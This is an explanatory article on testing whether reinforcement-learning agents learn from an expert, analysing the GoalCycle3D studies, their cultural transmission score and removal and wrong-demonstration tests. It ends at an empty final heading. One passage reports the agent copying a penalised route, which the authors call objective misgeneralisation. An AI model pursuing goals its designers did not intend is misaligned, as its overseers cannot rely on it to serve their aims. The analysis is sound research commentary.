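# Testing whether a learner copied an expert: removing the expert and giving wrong demonstrations

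## What it means to learn from an expert, and what can be mistaken for it

Social learning is learning helped by contact with others. Children, birds and chimpanzees do it, and researchers have trained artificial agents that do something similar. These agents share a simulated world with a more skilled partner and come to behave like it. Similar behaviour alone doesn't show that one agent learned from the other. Two agents may take the same route because one copied the other, or because it is the best route and each found it independently. To tell these cases apart, experimenters remove the skilled partner or have it demonstrate something wrong, then compare what the learner does step by step. Psychologists who study animals devised these methods decades before anyone applied them to software.

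*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes GoalCycle3D, a game the team built at Google DeepMind. Suppose an agent is in a simulated field with five coloured spheres. It gains a point each time it enters the next sphere in a certain circular order and loses a point when it enters a wrong one, but it starts without knowing the order. A guide that knows the order goes round the spheres, and soon the agent is going round in the same order. Did it learn the order from the guide? The reverse order scores just as well, so an agent that picks a circuit of *n* spheres at random has a 2/(*n* − 1)! chance of picking one that scores, which is one in twelve for five spheres. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the match, and others are more likely.

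### Experts, learners and two timescales

The guide is the expert, and the agent beside it is the learner. An expert can be a scripted program, a person, a trained animal (which animal researchers call a "demonstrator") or, for a language model, a set of worked examples in the prompt. An episode is one complete run of the task. A trajectory is the record of where an agent went and what it did at each step of an episode.

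The GoalCycle3D agent is a neural network that its makers trained by reinforcement learning. At every time step the network receives an observation and puts out an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Training seeks the policy π with the highest expected total reward from a starting state *s*₀,

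V_π(*s*₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ ],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in that sum rewards resemblance to the expert. An agent trained this way comes to copy only if copying pays.

Copying can help because the agent's sensors detect only part of the state of the world (partial observation). Here, they miss the rewarded order. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) gives an argument for why this matters in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the first version of the GoalCycle3D study. Suppose the agent could observe everything that determines its reward, and estimated the value of every possible state separately. The expert's movements do not change the reward for a sphere, so two states that differ only in what the expert is doing would have the same value, and training would give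 the agent no reason to watch the expert. When the order is hidden, the expert's movements provide evidence about it.

A learner can see an expert and still not learn from it. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) put novice agents in worlds where they could see experts, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to use the experts in difficult tasks.

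Copying also happens on two timescales, during training and within a single episode. In imitation learning, an algorithm adjusts the learner's weights during training until the learner reproduces a store of demonstrations. The GoalCycle3D agent's weights are fixed at test time, so anything it takes from the expert must be held in the running state of its memory and affect its actions before the episode ends. The agent learned how to use an expert during training, but it gets the particular order of goals from the expert, if it does so at all, during the episode. A language model likewise uses worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

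What a learner keeps from training is easily confused with what it keeps within an episode. Ndousse and colleagues report that social learning gave their agents skills that helped even when experts were no longer present, while the Cultural General Intelligence Team write that the same agents lack recall within an episode. Both can be true, because training can store a skill in the weights of a network that cannot retain a single demonstration.

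### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative to learning from an expert is independent discovery. An agent can try spheres, notice which ones lose it a point, and work out the order alone. In a small four-sphere world without obstacles, Bhoopchand and colleagues watched an agent learn first to follow its expert, then to remember the order once the expert had gone, and finally to test orders itself and settle on a right one whether or not the expert was there. Anyone who saw only the last stage, with expert and agent circling together, could easily think the agent was following the expert.

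An agent may also have memorised a route by seeing the same layout many times in training, and it may follow that route at test time while an expert happens to be going the same way. Testing on layouts the agent has never seen avoids this problem. For GoalCycle3D, the Cultural General Intelligence Team estimated how likely a test layout was to repeat a training layout by chance. Five spheres can be placed on a coarse grid of 25 blocks in 53,130 ways, and choosing five colours out of eight brings the total to about three million layouts. Training sampled at most 50 of these in flat, empty worlds of one of the test sizes.

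The same team also point out that an agent might behave a certain way just because a partner is present, without using any information from the partner. Psychologists call this social facilitation. Zentall's (2012) review, *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, gives the example of a rat that explores more when another animal is around and so discovers, on its own, a lever that yields food.

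An expert can also draw attention to a place or an object. Ducks in a pen may ignore a hole large enough to escape through unless they are near another duck as it goes out. Zentall asks whether seeing a ball roll through the hole would have a similar effect. If it would, the duck has learned where the hole is, and any moving object could have drawn its attention there. In the sphere game, an expert that lingers near one sphere might draw the agent there without the agent learning anything about the order.

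Following without retention is harder to dismiss, because a follower does use information from the expert. It collects points for as long as it has an expert to follow. Rats can learn to follow a trained rat to food in a T-shaped maze, but Zentall remarks that a block of wood on a string, or an arrow at the junction, could serve as the same kind of cue. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, describes artificial agents that similarly perform well while the expert is present and fail once it is gone. The psychologist B. G. Galef wrote in 1988, in a passage quoted in the GoalCycle3D preprint, that a leader's behaviour becomes part of the follower's own repertoire only if it comes under the control of stimuli that do not depend on the leader's presence.

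### Causal transfer and three comparisons

Definitions of observational learning are causal. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, require the observer's behaviour to change as a result of viewing the teacher. Zentall applies the term where the behaviour would have been very unlikely without a demonstrator. Both definitions are claims about what would have happened without the demonstration, and statisticians have a notation for such claims.

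Y(*d*) is what the learner does after demonstration *d*, and Y(0) is what the same learner does in the same task with no expert. These are called potential outcomes because either could happen, depending on which version of the episode the experimenter runs. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, define a causal effect on an individual as a difference between two potential outcomes. Their example is a heart transplant, which caused a patient's death if the patient died with it and would have lived without it. As Holland (1986) put it in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The effect of a demonstration can therefore differ depending on whether it is compared with no expert or with an expert that goes the other way.

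Causal transfer means that the learner behaves as it does because of what the expert showed, so a different demonstration would have produced different behaviour, written Y(*d*₁) ≠ Y(*d*₂). To count as copying, each behaviour must also resemble its own demonstration. An agent that reliably went the opposite way to its expert would be using information from the expert but would not be copying it.

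Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same individual at the same time. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways round it. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same from trial to trial, as most people do when they flick a light switch to find out what it controls. The other is to average over many individuals. The first approach is risky with an animal, because the experimenter can't return it to its state before it watched a demonstration. It is much safer with a network whose weights are fixed, because the experimenter can clear the network's memory, rebuild the same world and run the episode again with a different expert. Such networks often draw their actions from a probability distribution, so the experimenter still needs repeated runs to average out chance variation.

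Averages can hide effects, though. Hernán and Robins invent a family of 20 in which ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant changes the outcome for twelve people, harming six and helping six. An experimenter who mixed right and wrong demonstrations and looked only at the mean score could miss copying for the same reason, since an agent that copied everything would gain in some episodes and lose in others. Scores also can't reveal copying when *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two directions round the same circle, because both earn the same score. Y has to be the trajectory, or some feature of it such as the direction of travel.

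Three comparisons follow from this:

- Presence: Y(*d*) against Y(0), the same task with and without the expert.
- Content: Y(*d*₁) against Y(*d*₂), with an expert there both times but showing different things. The two demonstrations may be equally good, or one may be wrong.
- Retention: the experimenter removes the expert partway through and examines only what the learner does afterwards, to see whether it still matches *d*.

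The table gives what a positive result in each comparison excludes.

| Rival explanation | Presence: Y(*d*) differs from Y(0) | Content: Y(*d*₁) and Y(*d*₂) differ, each matching its demonstration | Retention: behaviour still matches *d* after the expert leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Route memorised in training | Excluded, unless company triggers the route | Excluded, unless the learner memorised both routes | Not excluded |
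| Reaction to company | Not excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Attention drawn to a place or object | Not excluded | Excluded if both demonstrations involve the same places and objects | Not excluded |
| Following without retention | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

A learner might have memorised several routes in training and use the expert only to choose which one to follow. Y(*d*₁) and Y(*d*₂) would then differ because the learner took its choice of route from the expert, but it would have learned the routes themselves in training. Testing on unfamiliar layouts guards against this, whichever comparison the experimenter makes.

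Content and retention are best tested in one experiment. The experimenter shows *d*₁ in half the episodes and *d*₂ in the other half, removes the expert, and compares only what the agent does afterward. However, an agent that follows a right demonstration also earns points, so after the expert leaves it may be repeating what earned points rather than what it saw. A wrong demonstration largely rules this out, because following it loses points, and an agent guided by its own rewards should stop following it.

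None of the comparisons shows exactly what the learner got from the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have remembered a path over the ground or the order of the spheres regardless of their positions. To distinguish the two, they suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears but keeping their order the same.

### Why removal alone is not enough

Removing the expert for a whole episode is the simplest of these tests to run, but it changes several things at once. The agent loses the information about the order, the expert's company, and a moving object it could follow. If the agent then does badly, any of these losses could be the reason, so comparing episodes with and without the expert cannot by itself show that information passed between them. Hernán and Robins argue that the "causal effect" of aspirin is meaningless until one specifies the dose, how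 it is taken and the alternative, and "the effect of the expert" is just as vague.

Leaving an idle expert in the world would remove the demonstration without removing the expert's company. Zentall argues that in the equivalent control for animal experiments, an inactive companion may distract the observer, or the observer may imitate its inactivity. Either could prevent the behaviour from appearing, even if the missing demonstration made no difference. An artificial agent trained to stay close to its expert could well stop beside an idle one. The content comparison avoids this problem because the expert is present and active in both conditions.

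If an artificial agent had an expert present in every training episode, removing the expert also puts the agent in a situation it has never encountered. A collapse in performance may then be due as much to unfamiliar input as to missing information. Expert dropout, which hides the expert during parts of the training episodes, reduces this problem. The GoalCycle3D agent was trained this way, and it kept circling after its expert was removed.

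Comparing scores with and without the expert can also fail to detect copying. An agent that can find a rewarded order by itself might score as well alone as with the expert, yet still copy the expert's direction whenever the expert is present.

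## GoalCycle3D: removing the expert

The GoalCycle3D team trained some agents without an expert, and hid the expert from others that had already learned to use one. To interpret either result, readers need to know how the game works, how much an agent could achieve by guessing, and how the team turned scores into a measure of learning from others.

### The hidden order

Each episode takes place in a square simulated world, which may have bumpy ground, tall obstacles to go around and low ones to jump over or crouch under. The program places the spheres, or goals, at random and picks a circular order for them. A player always earns a point for the first sphere it enters. It then earns a point for each next sphere in the order and loses a point for a wrong one. After a mistake, the player starts a new sequence, as if the wrong sphere had been its first. Re-entering the sphere it has just left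 earns nothing.

The chance of guessing a rewarded order of *n* goal spheres is 2/(*n* − 1)!. The order is a circle, so any sphere can count as the start. The other *n* − 1 can follow it in (*n* − 1)! ways, and two of these earn points. The chance is one in three with four goals and one in twelve with five. Bhoopchand and colleagues never use fewer than four goals, so a guess is always more likely to be wrong than right.

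Under these rules, whether random exploration loses points depends on the number of spheres. With five spheres, a player who picks each next sphere at random from the other four loses about 0.2 points per sphere entered over a long episode. After a first or wrong entry, two of those four would earn a point, because either direction is still open. After a correct entry the direction is fixed, and only one would. A beginner in a five-sphere game therefore does better by avoiding the spheres than by entering them at random. With four spheres, the same calculation gives an average of zero, so entering them at random doesn't lower the score on average.

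An agent that knows only part of the order can still score points. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested a scripted player in a five-goal game. It averaged 23.5 points on the full circuit, 12.6 when it kept to four neighbouring spheres, 8.3 with three and 1.2 with two. The partial circuits scored lower because the player lost a point each time it jumped from the last sphere back to the first. A middling score can therefore come from an agent that has learned only part of the order, or from one that has learned all of it but moves slowly.

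The agent senses the world through a 14 × 14 grid of simulated laser beams. Each beam returns the kind of object it hits, the distance and, for a sphere, the colour. The network also receives the reward from the previous step, so an agent with memory could in principle work out the order by trial and error.

### Scripted and recorded experts

During training, the expert is a scripted bot. The program gives it the correct order, and it walks to the centre of each sphere in turn. Touching a sphere is enough to score, so the bot's route is slightly longer than necessary and a good learner can outscore it.

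For many of the tests, the team used a human expert instead. A team member who knew the order played each test task alone, and the team then replayed the recording beside the agent. They switched off collisions for the recorded figure so that the agent could not knock it off course. The recorded figure could not react to the agent by waiting for it or correcting it, so any match between the two must come from the agent's behaviour. All the recordings come from a single player on the team, so Bhoopchand and colleagues make no statistical claim about how the agent would do with people in general.

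### How the team built the agent

The full agent has the name MEDAL-ADR, after its ingredients: memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomisation.

The agent's memory is an LSTM, a neural network whose internal state carries information from one time step to the next. The state consists of 512 numbers, which must hold everything the agent retains from a demonstration.

During training, the network also has to predict from its memory state where the expert is relative to the agent. The attention loss measures the error in this prediction, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss is turned off while the expert is hidden and at test time. It trains the agent to keep track of the expert's position but doesn't reward it for going the same way.

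In expert dropout, the expert switches between visible and hidden with probability *p* at each time step. Bhoopchand and colleagues began with *p* = 20/1800. An episode has 1,800 steps, so the expert appeared or disappeared about 20 times per episode and stayed visible or hidden for an average of 90 steps at a time. Later in training, *p* could vary from 2/1800 to 40/1800, which made the average period between switches as long as 900 steps or as short as 45. An agent that could only follow would earn nothing while the expert was hidden, so training steadily rewards continuing the order from memory. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a gradual version, in which the chance of seeing the expert falls from 1 in the first trial of an episode to 0 in the last.

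Automatic domain randomisation adjusts the difficulty of the tasks during training. It controls seven features: the size of the world, two measures of bumpiness, the density of tall and of low obstacles, the bot's speed and the dropout probability. Each feature starts with a narrow range, which the program widens when the agent's cultural transmission score rises above 0.85 and narrows when the score falls below 0.75. Because the score controls the difficulty, a training score that stays around 0.8 mostly reflects these two thresholds, and scores on tasks kept out of training are better evidence of cultural transmission.

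### The cultural transmission score

The cultural transmission score, or CT, combines three scores from the same trained agent on the same task:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

A_full is the agent's score with the expert present for the whole episode, A_half is its score with the expert present for only the first half, and A_solo is its score with no expert. E is the expert's score. Each half of the formula measures the agent's gain over its solo score, as a fraction of the expert's score.

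Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but retains nothing scores 20 when the expert stays throughout, 10 when the expert leaves halfway, and 0 alone. The first term is ½ × 20/20 = 0.5 and the second is ½ × 10/20 = 0.25, so CT is 0.75. The team treat this value as a sign of following without retention. But another agent might score 15, 15 and 0 in the same three conditions. It follows less well, earning only three quarters of the expert's points, but loses nothing when the expert leaves. Both terms are ½ × 15/20 = 0.375, so its CT is also 0.75.

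| Agent, with an expert that scores 20 | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly, recalls nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows imperfectly, recalls fully | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows perfectly, recalls fully | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Never scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, recalls nothing, loses points when alone | 20 | 5 | −10 | 1.125 |

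*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the 2022 preprint, acknowledges that CT does not distinguish well between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. The 2023 article omits this warning.

The last row of the table shows a separate problem. If a pure follower scores S when alone, it will score halfway between E and S when the expert leaves at the midpoint, and the formula reduces to CT = ¾ × (1 − S/E). This equals 0.75 only if S is zero. GoalCycle3D allows negative scores, so an agent that scores far enough below zero when alone can get a CT above 1 without remembering anything. A CT of 0 fits both an agent that has mastered the game and one that has learned nothing. To interpret a CT value, a reader needs the three scores behind it and preferably the points earned after the expert left.

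### Four phases of training

Bhoopchand and colleagues first trained an agent with memory, dropout and attention loss, but without adaptive difficulty, on four-goal games in a small empty world. They describe four phases.

At first the agent learned to move about and explore, and its score hardly improved. In the second phase it began to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. The team interpreted this as pure following. Videos of the agent support that interpretation, but the CT value alone could also fit partial recall. In the third phase CT approached 1 while the score continued to rise. This value is less ambiguous because, unless the agent outscores the expert or loses points when alone, CT can approach 1 only if the agent earns nearly as much as the expert in both halves of the episode.

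In the fourth phase, CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. The agent was now working out the order alone and going round more efficiently than the bot. Four spheres can form only three different circles if direction is ignored, so the agent could find the right one in a few attempts. CT fell because the expert no longer added to the agent's score. The drop gave no evidence that the agent had become less able to use an expert.

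The fourth phase was a problem for a study of learning from others, and the team used adaptive difficulty to avoid it. When they let the world grow from 16 to 37 metres across as the agent improved, training CT rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7. The 2022 preprint gives the reason for avoiding the fourth phase, which the team call "expediency". They wanted an agent that was good at learning from others, so they had to keep the tasks hard enough for an expert to remain useful. If the finished agent does badly alone, that is partly because the team stopped it from reaching the phase in which it would have done well.

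### Results on tasks kept out of training

The full agent trained for more than 300 hours. For analysis, Bhoopchand and colleagues chose a point in training when the agent's average training CT was at least 0.80 and the range of tasks was reasonably wide, so the results describe the agent when it was performing relatively well.

The team then measured CT with recorded human experts on hand-picked tasks that the agents had not trained on. CT reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four goals, even though the team's best agents had trained only on five-goal games. It was lower with five goals.

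A CT of 0.85 is good evidence that the expert mattered, but weaker evidence that the agent remembered what the expert did. If the agent never outscored its expert, it earned at most 15% of the expert's score when alone, so it was not finding the order by itself to any great extent. The figure is also higher than the 0.75 of a pure follower that scores zero alone. But a pure follower could still reach 0.85 by losing a few points when alone, about 2.7 if the expert scored 20.

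Another set of tests came closer to separating the two. A scripted expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the remaining 900. The team divided the agent's total score by the expert's score for its 900 steps. An agent that follows perfectly gets 1 if it recalls nothing and 2 if its recall is perfect. In five-goal games, the agent's recall was perfect no matter how often the route crossed itself. It also remembered well in four-goal games and in six-goal games with no crossings, neither of which it had seen in training. In six-goal games with many crossings, it could still follow perfectly, but its recall was worse.

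The 2022 preprint contains a similar result for difficult terrain. When obstacles and terrain were both well beyond the training range, the agent could follow almost perfectly but could not remember, and its score dropped below 1. The team suggest that large worlds may require longer training, a larger memory and longer stretches of experience in each training update, because each circuit takes more steps in a large world. In both cases the agent lost recall first and could still follow, as one would expect if the two are separate abilities and recall is harder.

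The preprint and the article don't describe the same settings throughout:

- The preprint places the four-phase experiment in a world of 16 × 16 metres, the article in one of 20 × 20.
- The preprint gives the held-out worlds as 32 × 32 metres, larger than any the agent had trained in. The article gives 20 × 20 for the empty worlds and keeps 32 × 32 for those with obstacles. The article's supplement still has the preprint's sizes.
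- To test one feature of the world at a time, the team held the others at the middle of their training range in the preprint and at their lowest values in the article.
- Only the preprint includes tests with an expert whose movements contain random errors. The agent could recall the right route with up to 30% noise, and at 50% it could still succeed by following.

The discrepancy in world size affects how widely the 0.85 applies. The selected agent trained in worlds of 20 to 26 metres, starting at 20. The 0.85 would therefore cover worlds larger than any in training if it was measured at 32 metres, but not if it was measured at 20.

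### How long the agent remembers

The most direct test of recall used episodes of ten consecutive trials, each 900 steps long. The expert was present in the first trial and absent from the other nine. The team reset nothing between trials, so the world, the goal order and the agent's memory all carried over, and the trials served only to divide up the score. They ran the test in four-goal worlds with scripted bots as experts and again with recorded human experts.

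Bhoopchand and colleagues compared MEDAL-ADR with ME-AL, an agent that had memory and the attention loss but had trained with the expert always visible, much like the earlier grid-world agents of Ndousse and colleagues. In the first trial after the expert left, MEDAL-ADR kept scoring but ME-AL could not. According to the paper, MEDAL-ADR kept performing well for several more trials. It had never experienced an episode longer than 1,800 steps, so everything after the second trial was outside its training.

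MEDAL-ADR can't have earned its later points by following the expert, because the expert was gone. Removing the expert doesn't show whether the agent was repeating what it had seen or what had earned it points, so the team also tried a wrong demonstration. Remembering the order was also unusually useful in this game, because the order never changes within an episode.

A separate comparison isolated the effect of expert dropout by training agents with and without it on five-goal games in worlds of fixed size, with ten random starts for each version. The agents without dropout learned faster at first, since they always had an expert to rely on, but ended with lower CT both in training and on held-out tasks. Dropout therefore affects what an agent does with a demonstration, because an agent whose expert never leaves gets no practice in acting without one.

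### Training without an expert and testing without one

The same series of experiments included an agent that had memory but never met an expert during training. It scored zero. Videos showed that it had learned to avoid the spheres altogether, which is sensible in a game where random exploration loses points.

This result is different from the failure of a trained agent when the experimenter hides the expert. Training without an expert produces a network with different weights, and comparing it with a network trained with an expert shows what experts contributed to the development of the skill. Hiding the expert from a trained network leaves its weights unchanged and shows how much its behaviour in that episode depends on the expert being there. Only the second comparison bears directly on whether the agent got the order of these particular spheres from this particular expert.

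An agent can need an expert during training but not at test time. The fourth-phase agent learned to follow and remember before it could play alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that experimentation does not emerge without earlier social learning, citing the agent that never met an expert. But that agent had a harder task. It played five-goal games with some low obstacles, while the fourth-phase agent played four-goal games in an empty world. With four goals, a random guess is four times as likely to succeed, and aimless wandering no longer loses points. The preprint also links the solitary agent's caution to the default exploration strategy of MPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm the team used, so an agent trained with a different algorithm might have found the order without help.

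Two other versions of the agent scored zero even though an expert was present for much of their training. One had no memory, and the other had no attention loss and ignored the expert. An expert's presence was therefore not enough for an agent to learn even to follow. Adaptive difficulty mattered in worlds with obstacles. An agent that faced the hardest tasks from the start hardly learned at all, and one given a random mix of easy and hard tasks reached about half the full agent's CT.

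CT can measure either kind of removal, depending on where the three scores come from. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) apply the formula to three separate agents: one trained with an expert, one trained without seeing an expert, and one trained with an expert for the first 50 steps of each episode. Their CT therefore measures what an expert adds to training. In GoalCycle3D, all three scores come from one trained agent, so the CT values from the two studies are not comparable.

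### Why a trained agent may fail alone

In a plot of a single episode without an expert, MEDAL-ADR fails to solve the task. The natural explanation is that the agent doesn't know the order because nobody has shown it, but at least two other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation for the low score after removal is that the situation is unfamiliar. This applies most clearly to ME-AL, whose expert was always present in training. The 2022 preprint attributes the failure to an agent that "becomes dependent on the presence of the expert" and lacks recall within an episode. That may be right, but the score would look the same if the agent remembered the order but could not use it.

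Dropout trains MEDAL-ADR to cope without the expert, but mostly when the expert comes and goes during an episode rather than when it is missing throughout. At the initial switching rate, an expert hidden at the start of an episode has about a two-in-a-billion chance of staying hidden for all 1,800 steps. Even at the lowest rate, the chance is only about 14%. The team also ran some episodes with no expert to calculate training CT, and these may have given the agent a little practice at acting alone for a whole episode.

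The other possibility is learned dependence. An agent may be able to try out orders but have learned that waiting for an expert earns more reward. If an expert usually appears soon, guessing at a five-goal order risks points that the agent could keep by waiting. Its low score without an expert would then reflect a habit learned in training. Adaptive difficulty encourages this habit because it keeps tasks at a level where relying on the expert remains worthwhile.

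The CT procedure already contains a better comparison, between the second half of the half-expert episode and the second half of the solo episode. The agent is alone and has the same weights in both, but in the half-expert episode it has spent the first half with an expert. If it goes round in the right order only in the half-expert episode, then the expert's absence alone can't explain its failure in the solo episode. The two situations still differ in more than information, because the agent that had an expert has also collected points and is already moving along the route. Even so, comparing the second halves removes much of the ambiguity of comparing an agent that has company with one that has none. CT obscures this comparison by adding both halves of the episode together, so the trial-by-trial scores are more informative about recall than the CT values.

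## GoalCycle3D: two equally good routes and a wrong demonstration

The team could not tell from scores alone what the GoalCycle3D agent had learned from its expert. They also recorded which way around the agent went when both directions earned the same reward, and what it did after an expert showed it a wrong order.

### Two orders that pay the same

In a two-option test, a task has two equally good solutions and the expert shows only one. Animal psychologists have used such tests since the 1960s. GoalCycle3D suits this kind of test because, of the 24 directed loops that five spheres can form, it rewards an order σ and its reverse σ⁻¹ equally.

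The two directions also have to be equally difficult. Bhoopchand and colleagues note in their supplement that this does not hold in a "chiral" world, where the terrain favours one direction. An obstacle that is easier to jump from one side, for example, could make one direction easier. The team ran the test in flat, empty worlds, where the loop is the same length both ways.

The agent must also have no preferred direction before the test. If the training bot had always gone clockwise, the agent might have learned to go clockwise and would then match a clockwise expert without watching it. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the program chose the expert's direction at random in every training and test task.

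The test used pairs of episodes in which the expert went in opposite directions. Pairing removes the effect of any remaining preference for one direction. Suppose an agent ignores its expert and goes in direction σ with probability *q*. It matches the expert with probability *q* when the expert shows σ and 1 − *q* when the expert shows σ⁻¹. The average is ½ for any *q*, the same as for an agent that chooses its direction at random.

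### What the 1,000 trials counted

For each of 1,000 trials, Bhoopchand and colleagues calculated what percentage of the agent's complete laps in a rewarded order went in the expert's direction. It was 100% in every trial.

An agent that ignored its expert would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching the expert's direction in all 1,000 trials. This calculation counts each trial once because laps within a trial are not independent. Once the agent has entered two spheres in a rewarded order, turning back loses it a point, so the first lap largely determines the direction of later laps. If the trials are independent of each other, 1,000 matches and no mismatches imply with 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is below about 0.3%.

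The percentage measures only direction, and it excludes unfinished laps and laps in a wrong order. An agent that made one clean lap and then made these mistakes for the rest of the episode would still score 100%. The supplement defines the fidelity of cultural transmission as reproducing the expert's behaviour "without mistakes", a stricter standard than this percentage measures.

The tasks came from the tests with four, five and six spheres, in which the expert leaves halfway, and the count also combines laps from before and after it leaves. While the expert is present, an agent that merely follows it will match its direction on every lap, so only the later laps test memory. According to the 2022 preprint, the agent took the same option as the expert in both periods, but neither version gives separate figures. In six-sphere games with many crossings, where the agent remembered poorly, most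 of the completed laps probably came from before the expert left.

A direction is also just one choice between two possibilities. An agent could follow the expert from one sphere to the next, then work out the rest of the order from the points it wins and loses. If it kept going the way it had started, it would match the expert's direction in every trial after copying only one step.

Even so, the result is strong evidence that the expert's direction influenced the agent's. When the experimenters changed the expert's direction, the agent's direction changed too, with the same tasks and network weights. Independent discovery, a reaction to the expert's presence, and attention drawn to the spheres cannot explain this change, because the two episodes in each pair differed only in the expert's direction.

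### The trajectory plots, condition by condition

The team also plotted where the agent and the expert went in individual episodes. Each plot shows position over time along the z-axis, which is horizontal in the Unity game engine, so a player that keeps circling the same spheres produces a repeating wave. The line changes to a sphere's colour when the player enters that sphere, and a cross marks each wrong entry by the agent.

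When the agent follows the expert, their lines rise and fall together. When it recalls the route, its line keeps the same wave and sequence of colours after the expert's line has ended. The colours show the order of visits. The exact path is harder to recover because the plots leave out the other ground coordinate, so a straight walk between two spheres can look much like a wide detour.

When the bot is absent for the whole episode, the agent does not solve the task. For that episode, this rules out that the agent can find the solution on its own, or that it has memorised a route it would walk with or without the bot. It does not rule out that the agent merely needs the bot to be present.

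When the bot shows a correct route for half the episode and then disappears, the agent reaches each sphere with the bot, then continues the same route alone. A follower with no memory would have stopped or wandered off. But the agent also earned points on this route, so it may be repeating what earned them.

The agent follows a bot that shows a wrong route for half the episode, and keeps repeating that route after the bot disappears. This result counts against most of the rival explanations. An agent working out the order for itself would have no reason to settle on a wrong one, and a route memorised in training would match the bot's only by chance. An agent that followed the bot without remembering the route would have stopped repeating it when the bot left.

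The preprint includes a further condition, which the article omits. The bot shows a correct route for 900 steps, then switches to an incorrect one while remaining visible, and the agent keeps following the bot. By the switch, the agent has earned points on the correct route for half an episode, and other tests show that it can remember such a route for a long time. An agent that repeated whatever had earned points would have stopped following the bot at the switch. Because the bot never leaves, this condition doesn't test whether the agent retains the wrong route, but it does suggest that a visible expert influences the agent more than its memory of the correct route or the points it loses.

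The agent behaved this way because it had trained only with near-perfect experts, so doing what the expert did had always earned points. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the result as objective misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. They suggest training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that an agent learns whom to copy and when to explore for itself.

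The wrong demonstration would be a less sensitive test for an agent trained in that way. The agent might learn a great deal from good experts and still reject a bad one after a few penalties, so its refusal to copy a wrong route would not show that it found the right routes without copying. Matching a wrong demonstration is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it.

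### Why a wrong match is more telling

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The rates below are assumed for illustration, not measured from the GoalCycle3D agent.

Suppose a copier matches its expert 95% of the time. A learner that solves the task alone matches a correct expert's direction half the time. One match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 in favour of copying, which is weak evidence. Ten matches in ten independent trials give a ratio of 1.9¹⁰, or about 600. If copying was initially judged ten times less likely than independent solving, it would now be about sixty times more likely.

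A match is much stronger evidence of copying when the demonstration is wrong. A learner that solves the task alone would almost never settle on the penalised loop that the expert showed. If it did so once in a hundred episodes, a single match would have a likelihood ratio of 95. A learner that picks one of the 24 loops at random would match the expert 1 time in 24, so a match favours copying over random choice by 0.95 × 24, or about 23. Two such matches give a ratio of about 520, nearly as high as the ten matches with correct demonstrations.

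| Kind of learner (assumed rates) | Matches the direction of a correct expert | Matches a given wrong loop |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole order | 95% | 95% |
| Finds a rewarded order alone | 50% | Almost never |
| Takes the direction from the expert and finds the order alone | 95% | Almost never |
| Picks a loop at random | 50% of its rewarded laps | 1 in 24, about 4% |

When the demonstrations are correct, a learner that takes only a direction from its expert matches the expert as often as a full copier does. The likelihood ratio between the two learners is therefore 1, and even 1,000 such trials can't tell them apart. A few trials with wrong demonstrations would be enough to distinguish them.

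How telling a wrong match is also depends on which wrong loop the expert shows, because under the rules of the game some wrong loops earn points overall. After a mistake, the player starts afresh and can earn its next point in either direction. Let A, B, C, D, E be the rewarded order. A player that goes round A, C, B, D, E loses a point at C, gains one at B, loses one at D, and gains one each at E and A. It comes out one point ahead on every lap. The 24 loops fall into four groups:

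| Example loop, when A, B, C, D, E is rewarded | Loops of this kind | Wrong entries per lap | Points per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 0 | +5 |
| A, C, B, D, E | 10 | 2 | +1 |
| A, B, E, C, D | 10 | 3 | −1 |
| A, C, E, B, D | 2 | 5 | −5 |

These totals are for one lap after the agent has settled into a loop, and they exclude the automatic point for the first sphere of the episode. An agent that avoids the spheres earns nothing, so continuing earns more than stopping on ten of the 22 wrong loops. An agent that repeats whatever has earned points might well keep following one of those ten. In a four-sphere game, every wrong loop totals exactly zero.

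Both versions of the study describe the wrong demonstration only as an "incorrect trajectory", but readers can work out its effect on the score from the crosses in the plot. In a five-sphere game, two crosses per lap mean a small gain, three mean a small loss, and five mean that the agent lost a point at every sphere. Five crosses would be by far the best evidence that the agent was repeating what the expert had shown, because the game would not have rewarded it at any point after its first sphere.

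### How far the causal claim holds

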